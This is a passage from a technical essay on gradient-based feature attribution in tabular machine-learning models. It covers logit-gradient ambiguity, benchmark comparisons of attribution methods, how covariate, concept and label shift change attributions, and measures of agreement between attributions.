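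*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that the gradient of the best possible classifier gives such a column non-zero importance. The paper treats this as an error because it defines an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) raises the same objection to a range of attribution methods. The objection is not convincing when the question is what the model relies on, because the model does use the clothing column and would predict worse without it. It would be an error, though, to read the gradient as evidence that clothing is associated with the disease.

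### Logit gradients are not unique

In a classifier with several classes, the ambiguity of logit gradients comes from the form of softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σₖ exp(zₖ). After adding any differentiable function g(x) to every logit, the probability of class i is

exp(zᵢ + g)/Σₖ exp(zₖ + g) = exp(g) exp(zᵢ)/[exp(g) Σₖ exp(zₖ)] = pᵢ.

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) cancels, but it changes the gradient of each logit from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g. Since g is arbitrary, the gradient of a single logit can be almost anything. This is the central observation of *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020).

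Suppose a lender's model has three risk classes with logits u, 0 and −u, where u is standardised income. Adding 5 × age to all three gives every logit a gradient of 5 for age, while the gradients for income are only 1, 0 and −1. The predicted probabilities still don't depend on age. Ordinary training does not rule out such a term, because the usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities.

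Differentiating a probability or a difference of logits avoids this problem, because g affects neither. The difference zₐ − z_b equals log(pₐ/p_b), so the probabilities determine it. A two-class model with one logit and a sigmoid doesn't have this ambiguity, because its logit equals log(p/(1 − p)).

For a confident model, the difference of logits is usually a better choice than the probability, because probabilities saturate. Using the difference requires choosing a comparison class, and the choice matters because the features that make an applicant high-risk rather than medium-risk may differ from those that make the applicant high-risk rather than low-risk.

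Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients often look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They hypothesized that the logits act as an implicit model of how the inputs are distributed within each class. When they trained image networks to make this implicit model more accurate, the gradients became better at identifying pixels that could be removed without reducing a network's accuracy. If the hypothesis also holds for tables, a logit gradient partly describes which rows are typical of a class, as well as how the model tells the classes apart.

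Using probabilities removes the ambiguity only when two models' probabilities match exactly. As an example, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 1 for each feature. They add that the loss and its gradient are close to zero on rows with very confident predictions, where random noise from training can easily dominate the gradient.

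### Identical labels with different gradients

Two classifiers that agree on every label can have completely different gradients. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this in Theorem 3.1. Let H be a two-class classifier that returns the sign of a score, and let g be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function, which need not be related to H. Then for any ε > 0 there is a score ĥ whose sign matches H at every point and whose gradient equals ∇g at every point farther than ε/2 from the decision boundary.

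The decision boundary divides the feature space into regions with one label each. In each region, the construction shifts g by a constant so that the score ĥ has the same sign as the label. In a region labelled +1, ĥ = g − inf g + c, where inf g is the greatest lower bound of g and c is a small positive constant. In a region labelled −1, ĥ = g − sup g − c, where sup g is the least upper bound. These shifts leave the gradient unchanged. Within ε/2 of the boundary, the construction also multiplies the score by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary, so that the score goes smoothly to zero there.

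Suppose a bank lends to applicants who earn more than 50 thousand dollars, and all applicants are between 18 and 80 years old. Let g = 0.01 × age, c = 0.01 and ε = 2. Applicants who earn more than 51 thousand dollars have a score of 0.01 × (age − 18) + 0.01, and those who earn less than 49 thousand have a score of 0.01 × (age − 80) − 0.01. In both groups, the gradient is zero for income and 0.01 for age. However, the decision depends only on income, which affects the score only between 49 and 51 thousand dollars.

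The theorem requires the labels to stay the same but allows the probabilities to differ. If the bank passed these scores through a sigmoid, an accepted 30-year-old would have a probability of 0.53 and an accepted 70-year-old 0.63. A model based on income alone would give them the same probability if they earned the same amount, so comparing probabilities would distinguish the two models. Two smooth models that give identical probabilities throughout a region also have identical probability gradients there.

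Black and colleagues argue that models with identical predictions are likely to have similar losses, so models of similar quality may have arbitrarily different gradients. This follows if quality means the error rate. It does not follow for cross-entropy, which most classification networks minimise and which depends on the probabilities. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to infer similar gradients from similar accuracy, but it does not show that trained networks behave like the constructed example. (The same paper does measure substantial disagreement between the attributions of networks trained with different random seeds.)

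### An earlier test on images

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used image data to test the assumption that features with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient magnitude and made two datasets, one keeping only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset. Their score, DiffROAR, is the accuracy of the top-pixel network minus the accuracy of the bottom-pixel network. A random ranking has an expected score of zero.

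For a fully connected network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the DiffROAR score was positive at every k below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, gradients did no better than a random ranking at most values of k. For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs had positive scores on all four datasets. Because DiffROAR trains new networks, it measures the information in the selected pixels, which the original network may not have used.

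Shah and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call feature leakage, and demonstrate it on data that could be laid out as a table. Each row has ten columns. One of the first five, chosen at random, holds the row's label, +1 or −1, and the other nine hold zero. A wide network with one hidden layer classified every row correctly, but its gradient had the same magnitude in all five informative columns, whichever one held the signal. They also prove that such a solution exists for a more general version of these data.

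They regard this as a gross violation of the assumption. Yet the gradient correctly shows that changing any of the four zeros would affect the output. It fails only to show which column determined the output for this row. Gradient times input would show this here, because it is zero wherever the value is zero.

Leakage may be lower in tables. When Shah and colleagues always put the informative part of their synthetic images at the top instead of placing it at random, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted it correctly. The columns of a table similarly have fixed meanings. But a column can still matter for some rows and not for others, as epoxides mattered for most compounds but not for steroids.

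### Benchmarks on tabular data

Katakam tested attributions on synthetic tables whose true scoring functions were known. Each table had 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. Each row's label was the class with the highest score once noise was added. In the linear task, the scores were weighted sums of five columns. The sparse nonlinear task also used five columns, with scores such as sin(x₀) + x₁² and x₂x₃ + x₄. The interaction task used six, with scores such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The remaining columns were noise.

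He trained a network on each table and compared five methods, including his own, AGOP-IxG. LIME fits a linear model to the network's predictions on random variations of the row, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Gradient times input was the closest of the five to the plain gradient, which he did not test. A column's true attribution was the magnitude of the true score's derivative times the column's distance from its mean, as a share of the row's total. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the true attributions, followed by the share of its attribution that went to noise columns. Both are averages over four runs, using only correctly classified test rows.

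| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 7% | 0.52; 24% | 0.53; 40% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17% | 0.36; 62% | 0.23; 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16% | 0.51; 41% | 0.47; 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56; 25% | 0.40; 45% | 0.43; 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52; 30% | 0.40; 46% | 0.43; 54% |

If attribution were spread evenly over the columns, noise columns would get 75% of the total in the first two tasks and 70% in the third. Gradient times input did better than this, but on the interaction task it still gave noise columns more than half.

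This probably does not measure faithfulness to the network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks classified all their training rows correctly but only about 85% of the test rows. The labels contained random errors, so the networks had to memorise some of them, and they may well have used the noise columns to do so. If so, an attribution that gives these columns weight is accurate. Katakam makes this point about misclassified rows, but it also applies to correctly classified ones. His filter may remove real, though undesirable, dependence on noise.

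The true attributions are also not unique. Subtracting the first class's score from all three scores leaves every label unchanged, but the first class's score is then zero and no longer depends on any column. The networks' attributions are ambiguous in the same way, because Katakam differentiated the largest logit. This ambiguity could explain some of the low correlations. Using differences between the true scores, and between the logits, would have avoided it.

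On real data, he replaced the highest-ranked columns with their means, retrained the network and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The methods performed almost identically. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 on the Adult income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on credit-card defaults. Gradient times input came second on the Adult data and last on the credit-card data. For four of the five methods, replacing the top 5–10% of columns in the Adult data slightly raised accuracy, perhaps because other columns carried the same information.

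Murphy and Shrestha did test the plain gradient. They trained networks with two hidden layers to predict bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality, and explained 1,000 test rows from each dataset with eight methods. For sufficiency, they kept the top 20% of features and replaced the others with their means. For comprehensiveness, they replaced the top 20%. The table below shows the resulting changes in the prediction for five of the methods, in standard deviations of the outcome, with sufficiency first. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. (KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that needs only the model's predictions.)

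| Method | Bicycle rentals | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.50; 0.68 | 1.02; 1.06 | 0.75; 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50; 0.64 | 0.91; 1.40 | 0.70; 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.51; 0.64 | 0.53; 1.01 | 0.70; 0.89 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.38; 0.85 | 0.45; 1.02 | 0.64; 1.01 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.37; 0.82 | 0.53; 1.07 | 0.67; 0.93 |

The plain gradient did poorly on sufficiency, especially for house prices, where keeping its top features left more than twice the error of keeping KernelSHAP's. Its comprehensiveness on the same data was about equal to KernelSHAP's. SmoothGrad had the highest comprehensiveness of the eight methods on that data but one of the worst sufficiency scores, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

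These measures favour methods that replace features, as Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge. A plain gradient doesn't include a value's distance from the mean, which largely determines the effect of replacing that value. Their directional test has the same problem. It starts with every column at its mean and restores the row's own values, once from highest to lowest attribution and once in reverse. Predictions along the way should be higher in the first order. The plain gradient scored 0.10, 0.02 and −0.59 on the three datasets, against 1.01, 2.35 and 1.51 for KernelSHAP. Even for an exactly linear model, the plain gradient's expected score would be zero. If the slope for income is positive, restoring an applicant's income raises the prediction only if the applicant earns more than the mean, but the slope is the same for applicants who earn less.

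*Pando* (2026) reports a more favourable result for 720 fine-tuned models. Among methods with access to a model's internals, only gradient-based attribution consistently helped to predict the model's behaviour. The models were not ordinary tabular networks, so the result shows only that gradients can carry useful information about a model.

### When a gradient is a fair local description

A gradient describes a model fairly well near a row if the model is close to linear over the changes the reader cares about. An analyst can check this by making those changes and comparing the predictions. In the loan example, the gradient was nearly right for applicant B paying off 5 thousand dollars of debt, but for paying off the whole 50 thousand it gave an increase of 1.0, twice the true increase of 0.5.

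The input changes should also be possible. When columns vary together, the analyst should change them together and report the derivative along that direction, because the gradient's separate entries for those columns may reflect little more than the model's initial weights. For a model with several classes, the analyst should differentiate a probability or a difference of logits.

Even under these conditions, the gradient does not explain why a prediction is high or low. Explaining that requires a reference point, such as the average applicant, and a method that accounts for the distance from it. A zero entry also does not show that the model ignores a column. The couple's score depended on both incomes even though its gradient was zero for each, and an analyst would have had to change both at once to discover this.

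## How a change of environment changes the attributions

An average attribution depends on the model's function and on the rows where the analyst evaluates its gradient. A new environment supplies different rows, and it often leads the analyst to retrain the model, which changes the function as well. Some methods also compare each row with background data, so their scores can change even when the row and the function stay the same. (The examples with invented numbers below are illustrative calculations, not published results.)

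Let A(f, P) be the mean absolute gradient of a model f over rows drawn from a distribution P. When the model changes from f₀ to f₁ and the rows change from P₀ to P₁, the total change in the attribution is

A(f₁, P₁) − A(f₀, P₀) = [A(f₀, P₁) − A(f₀, P₀)] + [A(f₁, P₁) − A(f₀, P₁)].

The first bracket holds the model fixed and measures the effect of the new rows. The second compares the retrained model with the original on the new rows and measures the effect of the new function.

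### The same model on different rows

The model f = x₁² + 2x₂ has gradient (2x₁, 2). If x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean absolute gradients are (1, 2) and x₂ ranks first. If x₁ is uniformly distributed between 2 and 3, they are (5, 2) and x₁ ranks first. Covariate shift alone reverses the ranking, although the gradient at any given row does not change. Both rankings are correct for the range of x₁ over which they were computed.

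The size of the change depends on the model's curvature. Here the slope for x₁ rises by 2 for each unit of x₁, and the mean of x₁ rises by 2, so the mean slope rises by 4. A linear model has no curvature, so new rows can't change its average gradient.

A change in one column's distribution can change another column's attribution. In the model f = x₁x₂, the gradient for x₁ is x₂. If x₂ is always positive and its mean rises from 1 to 4, the mean gradient for x₁ also rises from 1 to 4, even if x₁ has the same distribution in both environments.

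A change in the mix of groups also changes the average attribution. Suppose a loan model's gradient for income is 0.02 for employed applicants and 0.005 for everyone else. The average gradient is then 0.017 in a branch where 80% of applicants are employed and 0.011 in a branch where 40% are. Reweighting the second branch's applicants so that 80% are employed raises its average to 0.017, so the employment mix accounts for the whole difference.

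*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a change in a fixed model's average prediction. In a decision tree, this average depends only on the share of rows that takes each branch. The method switches these shares from their old values to their new ones in every possible combination, and credits each share with its average effect. In a tree that predicts Californian house prices, moving from low-income to high-income areas raised the average prediction by $60,400. More than half of this increase came from a larger share of houses with more than six rooms and, among those houses, a smaller share with more than one bedroom. The paper does not study gradients, but a mean gradient is also an average over rows, so an analyst could break down a change in it the same way.

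Covariate shift leaves the true relation unchanged, but new rows can also lie outside the range of the training data, where the model may not have learned that relation. Suppose the true relation is x₁² + 2x₂ everywhere, and an analyst trains a piecewise linear network on rows with x₁ between 0 and 1. The network may follow the curve closely in that range and then continue in a straight line with a slope of about 2. Its mean gradient for x₁ between 2 and 3 would be about 2, whereas the true mean slope is 5. The attribution correctly describes the network but understates the effect of x₁ in the new region.

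Retraining can hide these changes. If the relation changes to 0.2x₁² + 2x₂ in the second region and the new model learns it exactly, the mean gradient for x₁ there is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. An analyst who evaluates each model on its own region's rows gets mean gradients of (1, 2) for both models, because the new rows added 4 to the attribution of x₁ and the new function subtracted 4. Comparing the two models on the same rows would reveal the difference.

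### When the relation itself changes

Under concept shift, the same features predict a different outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps. States have their own eligibility rules, so a household in one state may receive food stamps while an identical household in another does not.

A variant of the earlier hospital example shows what this does to attributions. The risk factor X₁, the severity Y and the blood marker X₂ are now related by

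Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = bY + noise.

X₁ and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. In one hospital, b = 1, so the disease raises the marker. In another, b = −1, perhaps because doctors there give severe cases a drug that suppresses the marker.

The best prediction of Y combines two pieces of evidence. X₁ estimates Y with an error variance of 1. X₂/b also estimates Y, with an error variance of 1/b². Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its error variance gives

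(X₁ + b² · X₂/b)/(1 + b²) = (X₁ + bX₂)/(1 + b²).

The gradient is therefore (1/(1 + b²), b/(1 + b²)), and the mean squared error is 1/(1 + b²). The table compares three ways of handling the move from the first hospital to the second.

| Model | Gradient at b = 1 | Squared error at b = 1 | Gradient at b = −1 | Squared error at b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted in each hospital | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
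| Fitted at b = 1 and kept | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| Uses X₁ only | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The kept model's attributions stay constant and still describe it correctly, but its error in the second hospital is seven times as large as in the first. Its prediction there differs from the true severity by X₁ + 1.5 × (the noise in Y) − 0.5 × (the noise in X₂), which has a variance of 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. This is worse than predicting the average severity for every patient, which would give an error of 2.

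The refitted model's attribution for the marker has to change sign because a high marker now indicates a milder case. An analyst who reported only magnitudes would see 0.5 for both features in both hospitals and miss the change. The ranking can also change without a change of sign, since the refitted gradient is (0.8, 0.4) at b = 0.5 and (0.2, 0.4) at b = 2.

The model that uses only X₁ is the invariant predictor, with constant attributions and an error of 1 instead of 0.5. The kept model's error in a hospital with coefficient b is 0.5b² − 1.5b + 1.5, which is lower than the invariant predictor's as long as b stays between about 0.38 and 2.62.

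Attributions that stay constant across environments may or may not be correct, because correct attributions may have to change with the environment. Even after refitting, the gradient for the marker still describes what the marker predicts, not the effect of treating it.

Linear regression on equal numbers of rows from the two hospitals gives the gradient (1, 0), because the two opposite relations with the marker cancel. A neural network can predict better by using the signs of X₁ and X₂ to help infer which hospital a row came from, since they tend to match in the first hospital and differ in the second. The best prediction from the pooled rows is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ · tanh(x₁x₂/2). Its gradient for the marker is 0.55 at the row (2, 2) and −0.55 at the row (2, −2). Although the model is fixed, its average gradient for the marker is correctly positive in the first hospital and correctly negative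 in the second. A rule that attributions should agree between environments would penalize the model for this difference.

An analyst without new outcomes may not notice that a model still in use has failed. In the hospital example, the correlation between the two features changes from 0.58 to −0.58, which could serve as a warning. But if a state changes only its eligibility rules, the households' features stay the same, and so do the fixed model's predictions and gradients. Only new records of who receives food stamps would reveal the change. *Explanation Shift* (2023), which studies how shifts affect the explanations of tabular models, cites theorems that it is impossible to predict how much a model will degrade.

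### Missing columns

A missing column can cause other types of shift besides concept shift. Reddy and colleagues trace all the common types of shift to an unmeasured variable U whose distribution differs between environments. If U affects the features and only the features affect the outcome, the result is covariate shift. If U affects the outcome and the outcome affects the features, the result is label shift. If U directly affects both the features and the outcome, all these types of shift can occur together.

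An unmeasured variable can give a model a stable gradient with the wrong sign. Suppose savings equal income minus rent, all in thousands of dollars a year, and the table has no column for rent. Incomes average 40 in one city, where everyone pays 10 in rent, and 60 in another, where everyone pays 45. Incomes have a standard deviation of 5 in both. Within each city, every extra thousand of income adds a thousand to savings, so the slope is 1. But average savings are lower in the richer city, 15 compared with 30, and linear regression on equal numbers of rows from both cities gives a slope of −0.4. Because the gradient is −0.4 at every row, no test of agreement between the cities would detect that it has the wrong sign in both.

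Reddy and colleagues demonstrate the same reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in a simulation. The outcome rose with the observed feature within every environment, but linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Several methods designed to work in new environments, including the invariant method of Arjovsky and colleagues, gave similar results. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's mean, recovered the correct direction. Adding a column with information about the hidden variable improved predictions in new environments.

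Both remedies work on the two cities. With each city's mean income as an extra column, regression gives savings = income − 1.75 × (city mean) + 60, and the gradient for income is 1. But the extra column is only a substitute for rent. In a third city with a mean income of 50 and a rent of 20, the formula underestimates everyone's savings by 7.5, though its gradient for income is still correct. A column for rent would also correct the predictions.

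Reddy and colleagues conclude that good predictions in new environments require relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones. For attributions, the example suggests that a disagreement between gradients fitted separately in each environment and the gradient fitted on pooled data is a reason to look for a missing column.

### When a class becomes rarer

Label shift changes the outcome's relation to the features in a restricted way. For a two-class outcome where class 1 has overall frequency π, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of class 1 at row x as

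log[p/(1 − p)] = log[P(x | Y = 1)/P(x | Y = 0)] + log[π/(1 − π)].

By definition, label shift doesn't change the first term, and the second term doesn't depend on x, so the gradient of the log-odds is the same before and after the shift. A lender whose default rate changes in this way can correct the model by adjusting its intercept, which leaves the log-odds attributions unchanged.

The gradient of the probability does change, because it equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds have a slope of 1 for some feature, and the overall frequency of class 1 falls from 50% to 10%. The intercept then falls by log 9, or about 2.2. For a row equally typical of both classes, the probability of class 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the probability gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

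Other rows become more sensitive under the same shift. A row with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which drop to even odds, so the derivative of its probability with respect to its log-odds rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The shift therefore gives some rows more weight in the average gradient and others less, which can change the ranking of the features. Suppose one row has a probability of 0.5 and log-odds slopes of (2, 1), and another has a probability of 0.9 and slopes of (1, 3). Their average probability gradient is about (0.30, 0.26) before the shift and (0.22, 0.42) after it.

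These calculations compare two correct models, one for each class frequency. If the lender keeps the old model, neither gradient changes at any row, and the predicted probabilities are too high. The average gradient can still change because the mix of rows changes. For example, if the log-odds gradient averages 1 over class 1 rows and 0.2 over the rest, the overall average falls from 0.6 to 0.28 when class 1 shrinks from 50% to 10% of the rows. So the log-odds gradient is a safe choice for label shift only if the analyst compares the same rows or the model's log-odds are linear.

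A lender who retrains the model instead of adjusting its intercept will see some further change in the attributions, because training is partly random and a rare class leaves fewer examples to learn from.

### Attributions that depend on background data

SHAP scores a feature by comparing predictions with and without it, and usually replaces a missing feature with values from a background dataset. For a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the row's value and the background mean. Suppose the model is x₁ + 0.2x₂ and the row is (0, 0). If the background mean of x₂ is −5, the score of x₂ is 0.2 × 5 = 1. With a background from another region, where the mean is 5, the score becomes −1, even though the model, the row and the gradient of 0.2 are unchanged. Integrated Gradients is sensitive to its baseline in the same way, as the loan example showed.

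Changing a model far from a row can also change that row's SHAP score. With a single feature, the SHAP score is the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. Suppose half the background rows have x = 0 and half have x = 10. Two models are identical near x = 0, where both return x, but at x = 10 the first returns 10 and the second returns −10. The score at x = 0 is then −5 for the first model and 5 for the second.

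In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated patients, each with two measurements, X₁ and X₂. Group A had 1,000 patients, and groups B and C had 5,000 each. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the second, groups A and B kept this formula, while group C followed a different one that included a small multiple of the product X₁X₂. The researchers trained a neural network on each dataset and explained the prediction at (0, 0), the centre of group A.

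For the first network, SHAP gave both features positive scores, with X₁ higher. For the second, X₁'s score increased and X₂'s became negative. LIME gave more consistent scores. Gajewski and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the networks with the formulas themselves, so training errors do not explain the change.

Their experiment changed the model as well as the data, since the function for group C was different. It therefore shows the effect of a distant change in the function, whereas the linear example above isolates the effect of new background rows under a fixed model. Gajewski and colleagues also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that, for piecewise linear models, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give arbitrarily different attributions to two models that behave identically around the row.

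SHAP's dependence on distant data is a flaw if the reader wants to know how the model responds to changes in a patient's measurements. A gradient or another local method is more suitable for that question. But Gajewski and colleagues go too far in calling the dependence an inherent flaw, because a reader may instead want to know why the patient's prediction differs from the average patient's, and that answer should change when the average does.

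VARSHAP replaces the background dataset with random variations centred on the row. It scores a feature by how much the variance of the output falls when that feature is held at its actual value. The VARSHAP paper describes the method as resilient to global shifts in the data, but the variance of the random variations is still set in proportion to each feature's variance in the training set. For a linear model with coefficient w, the size of the score is therefore proportional to w² times the feature's training variance. If the standard deviation of a feature doubles after retraining on data from a new region, its score quadruples, even when w stays the same. Squaring also removes the sign, so the blood marker would get the same score with a coefficient of 0.5 as with −0.5.

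### Which shifts are common in real tables

Under covariate shift, a model that had learned the true relation could keep both its function and its gradients. However, the best evidence suggests that concept shift, a change in P(Y | X), is more common in practice, at least among the shifts that reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) revises and extends the study by Liu and colleagues that first reported this. Its current version covers 172 pairs of environments from eight tabular datasets, and concept shift is still the most prevalent type, whereas the machine learning literature, as the paper notes, concentrates on covariate shift.

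Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, examined far more pairs. They used American census data to predict whether people earn at least $50,000, whether they still live at last year's address and whether they have public health insurance. Each task has 51 source regions with 50 targets each, for a total of 7,650 pairs. They split each loss of performance into parts due to covariate shift and concept shift, and found that concept shift accounted for most of the loss. They argue that evidence from image models is a poor guide to tables, because people label the same picture consistently wherever it comes from.

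The pairs are not fully independent evidence, because each state appears in 100 pairs per task and all three tasks come from the same survey. The comparisons are also between places, so they show little about changes over time or between institutions such as hospitals.

Another result from Zeng and colleagues supports their reading. They turned each row into text, encoded it with a language model and trained a small network on the result. On the insurance task, updating the network with 32 labelled rows from the target state improved its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Among the 100 pairs with the strongest concept shift, the score improved by 5.8 points. We would expect this if the best function differs between the states in those pairs, but the result does not show how the attributions to individual columns would change.

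*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) separated training and test data by time and by conditions such as climate or wind speed. Models trained in the ordinary way had an average error 28.6% higher on unfamiliar conditions than on familiar ones when predicting air temperature. For the power consumption of cargo ships, the gap was 6.6% on simulated data and 58.3% on real sensor data. The paper does not divide these gaps by type of shift. The larger gap on real ships could come from conditions that the sensors don't record, which would be concept shift, or from training and test conditions that differ more than they do in the simulated data.

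The division into types relies on a simple identity. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected loss at row x under the old relation between features and outcome, and Z₁(x) its expected loss under the new one. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes the change in average loss as

(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new rows. The first term is the effect of covariate shift and the second is the effect of concept shift. For the kept model in the hospital example, Z₀ is 0.5 at every row, so the first term is zero. The whole increase of 3 comes from concept shift, even though the features' correlation also changed. The same work looks for subgroups with large losses, because a shift may affect some people severely while leaving the average almost unchanged.

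Using the identity requires the expected loss under the old relation at the new rows, but the old data may contain no rows like them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the environments' features cover different ranges, and proposes a replacement. The first example in this discussion had that problem. If x₁ lies between 0 and 1 in one region and between 2 and 3 in another, no data can show whether the outcome's relation to x₁ differs between the regions at the same value of x₁. Estimates of how much concept shift contributes are therefore most reliable when the environments contain similar people or objects, as neighbouring states probably do.

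Even a perfect division of the accuracy loss between covariate shift and concept shift would be a poor guide to how attributions change. A model that has learned x₁² + 2x₂ exactly loses no accuracy when x₁ moves from between 0 and 1 to above 1, yet the ranking of its features reverses. Conversely, if a recession raises every applicant's log-odds of default by the same amount, concept shift causes the entire loss of accuracy, but the correct new model has the same log-odds gradient as the old one. Concept shift is common, so models often need retraining, but how much their attributions then change has to be measured directly.

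## Measuring agreement between attributions

An analyst needs a measure of agreement to quantify how much an attribution has changed. The measure compares two attributions but does not test whether either is correct. Several measures are in use, and they can give opposite results for the same pair.

Suppose a lender retrains its model, and one applicant's gradient changes from g = (−0.1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.3) to h = (−0.3, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1). The entries are for debt, missed payments, savings and income, all standardised. Missed payments has the largest magnitude both times, but income ranks second before retraining and debt ranks second afterwards. In the table, "top-k" means the k features with the largest magnitudes, and k is 2.

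| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | The length of g − h, √(0.2² + 0.2²) | 0.283 |
| Cosine similarity | g·h divided by the product of the two lengths, 0.26/0.30 | 0.867 |
| Feature agreement | Share of top-k features common to both gradients | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | Share of top-k features common to both and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share of top-k positions that hold the same feature | 0.5 |
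| Consistent direction of contribution | 1 if every feature in either top-k set has the same sign in both gradients, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Signed-set agreement | 1 if the top-k sets are identical, signs included, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks by magnitude and n is the number of features | 0.2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs with the same order by magnitude | 0.5 |

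Consistent direction is 1 because debt, missed payments and income all keep their signs. Signed-set agreement is 0 because debt has replaced income in the top two. Both results matter to an applicant who is trying to earn more, because extra income still raises the score, but by only a third as much as before.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their ranking measures on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 counted different top features as a disagreement, 19 counted different signs and 18 counted a different order. All but one said the raw values were not comparable, but they were thinking of methods that score on different scales, such as LIME and SHAP. An analyst who uses one method throughout, with the same output and units, can compare the values too.

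### Distance and cosine similarity

Euclidean distance falls when both gradients shrink. Dividing g and h by 10 reduces the distance between them to 0.028, although the features keep their signs and order. In practice, gradients can shrink because the model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, or because weight decay is heavier. Meyer and colleagues found much smaller distances with heavier weight decay, and smaller gradients could account for part of this. Their top-k scores also improved, so shrinkage is probably not the whole explanation. Reporting the average gradient length alongside the distance would help readers judge how much shrinkage contributes.

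Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, since it ignores length. If retraining made every slope ten times as steep, the cosine would still be 1. It is also undefined when either gradient is zero, as in the saturated model of the couple's income. Some software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so it returns 0, the same score two unrelated gradients would get. Leaving out these rows is no better if there are many of them, because the average then covers only applicants with nonzero gradients.

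A single large entry can also keep cosine similarity high when smaller entries change. The gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the second feature's gradient has changed sign.

### Rankings and near-ties

Top-k measures can change sharply when two features are almost tied. For the attributions (0.500, 0.301, 0.300) and (0.500, 0.300, 0.301), the cosine is above 0.9999, but the top-2 feature agreement is 0.5 and the signed-set agreement is 0. Signed-set agreement is especially abrupt because it is 1 when sign agreement is 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average over a test set is the share of rows with perfect sign agreement. With k = 5, replacing one feature lowers a row's sign agreement from 1 to 0.8 and its signed-set agreement from 1 to 0.

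Consistent direction is less sensitive to near-ties but more sensitive to small entries. If a feature has a gradient of 0.3 in one model and −0.001 in the other, the whole row scores 0.

Rank correlation has no cutoff, but it gives unimportant features as much weight as important ones. Suppose that only 2 of a table's 20 columns matter and that they hold the first two ranks in both models, while the other 18 have tiny gradients in random order. The expected rank correlation is then only 0.27. The correlation also depends on whether the analyst ranks magnitudes or signed values. For g and h, it is 0.2 by magnitude and 0.8 by signed value.

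*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) suggests handling unstable rankings more strictly, by reporting that one feature outranks another only if every well-performing model ranks them in that order. One exception among 1,000 models is enough to withdraw the claim, because that model also predicts well. This rule would leave the near-tie above unordered. However, it requires a cutoff for "well-performing", and a neural network may have too many good solutions for anyone to search them all.

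The choice of measure also matters on real tables. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three tables, changing only the initial weights. They kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy, and these made almost indistinguishable predictions. For gradient-based methods, Euclidean distances between the networks' attributions were small, but the top-k measures showed large disagreement in nearly all cases. The researchers advise against relying on either kind of measure alone. They differentiated softmax probabilities, so saturation may have contributed to the small distances. They also compared only rows to which both networks gave the same label, which leaves out the rows where the networks differ most.

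### The number of columns

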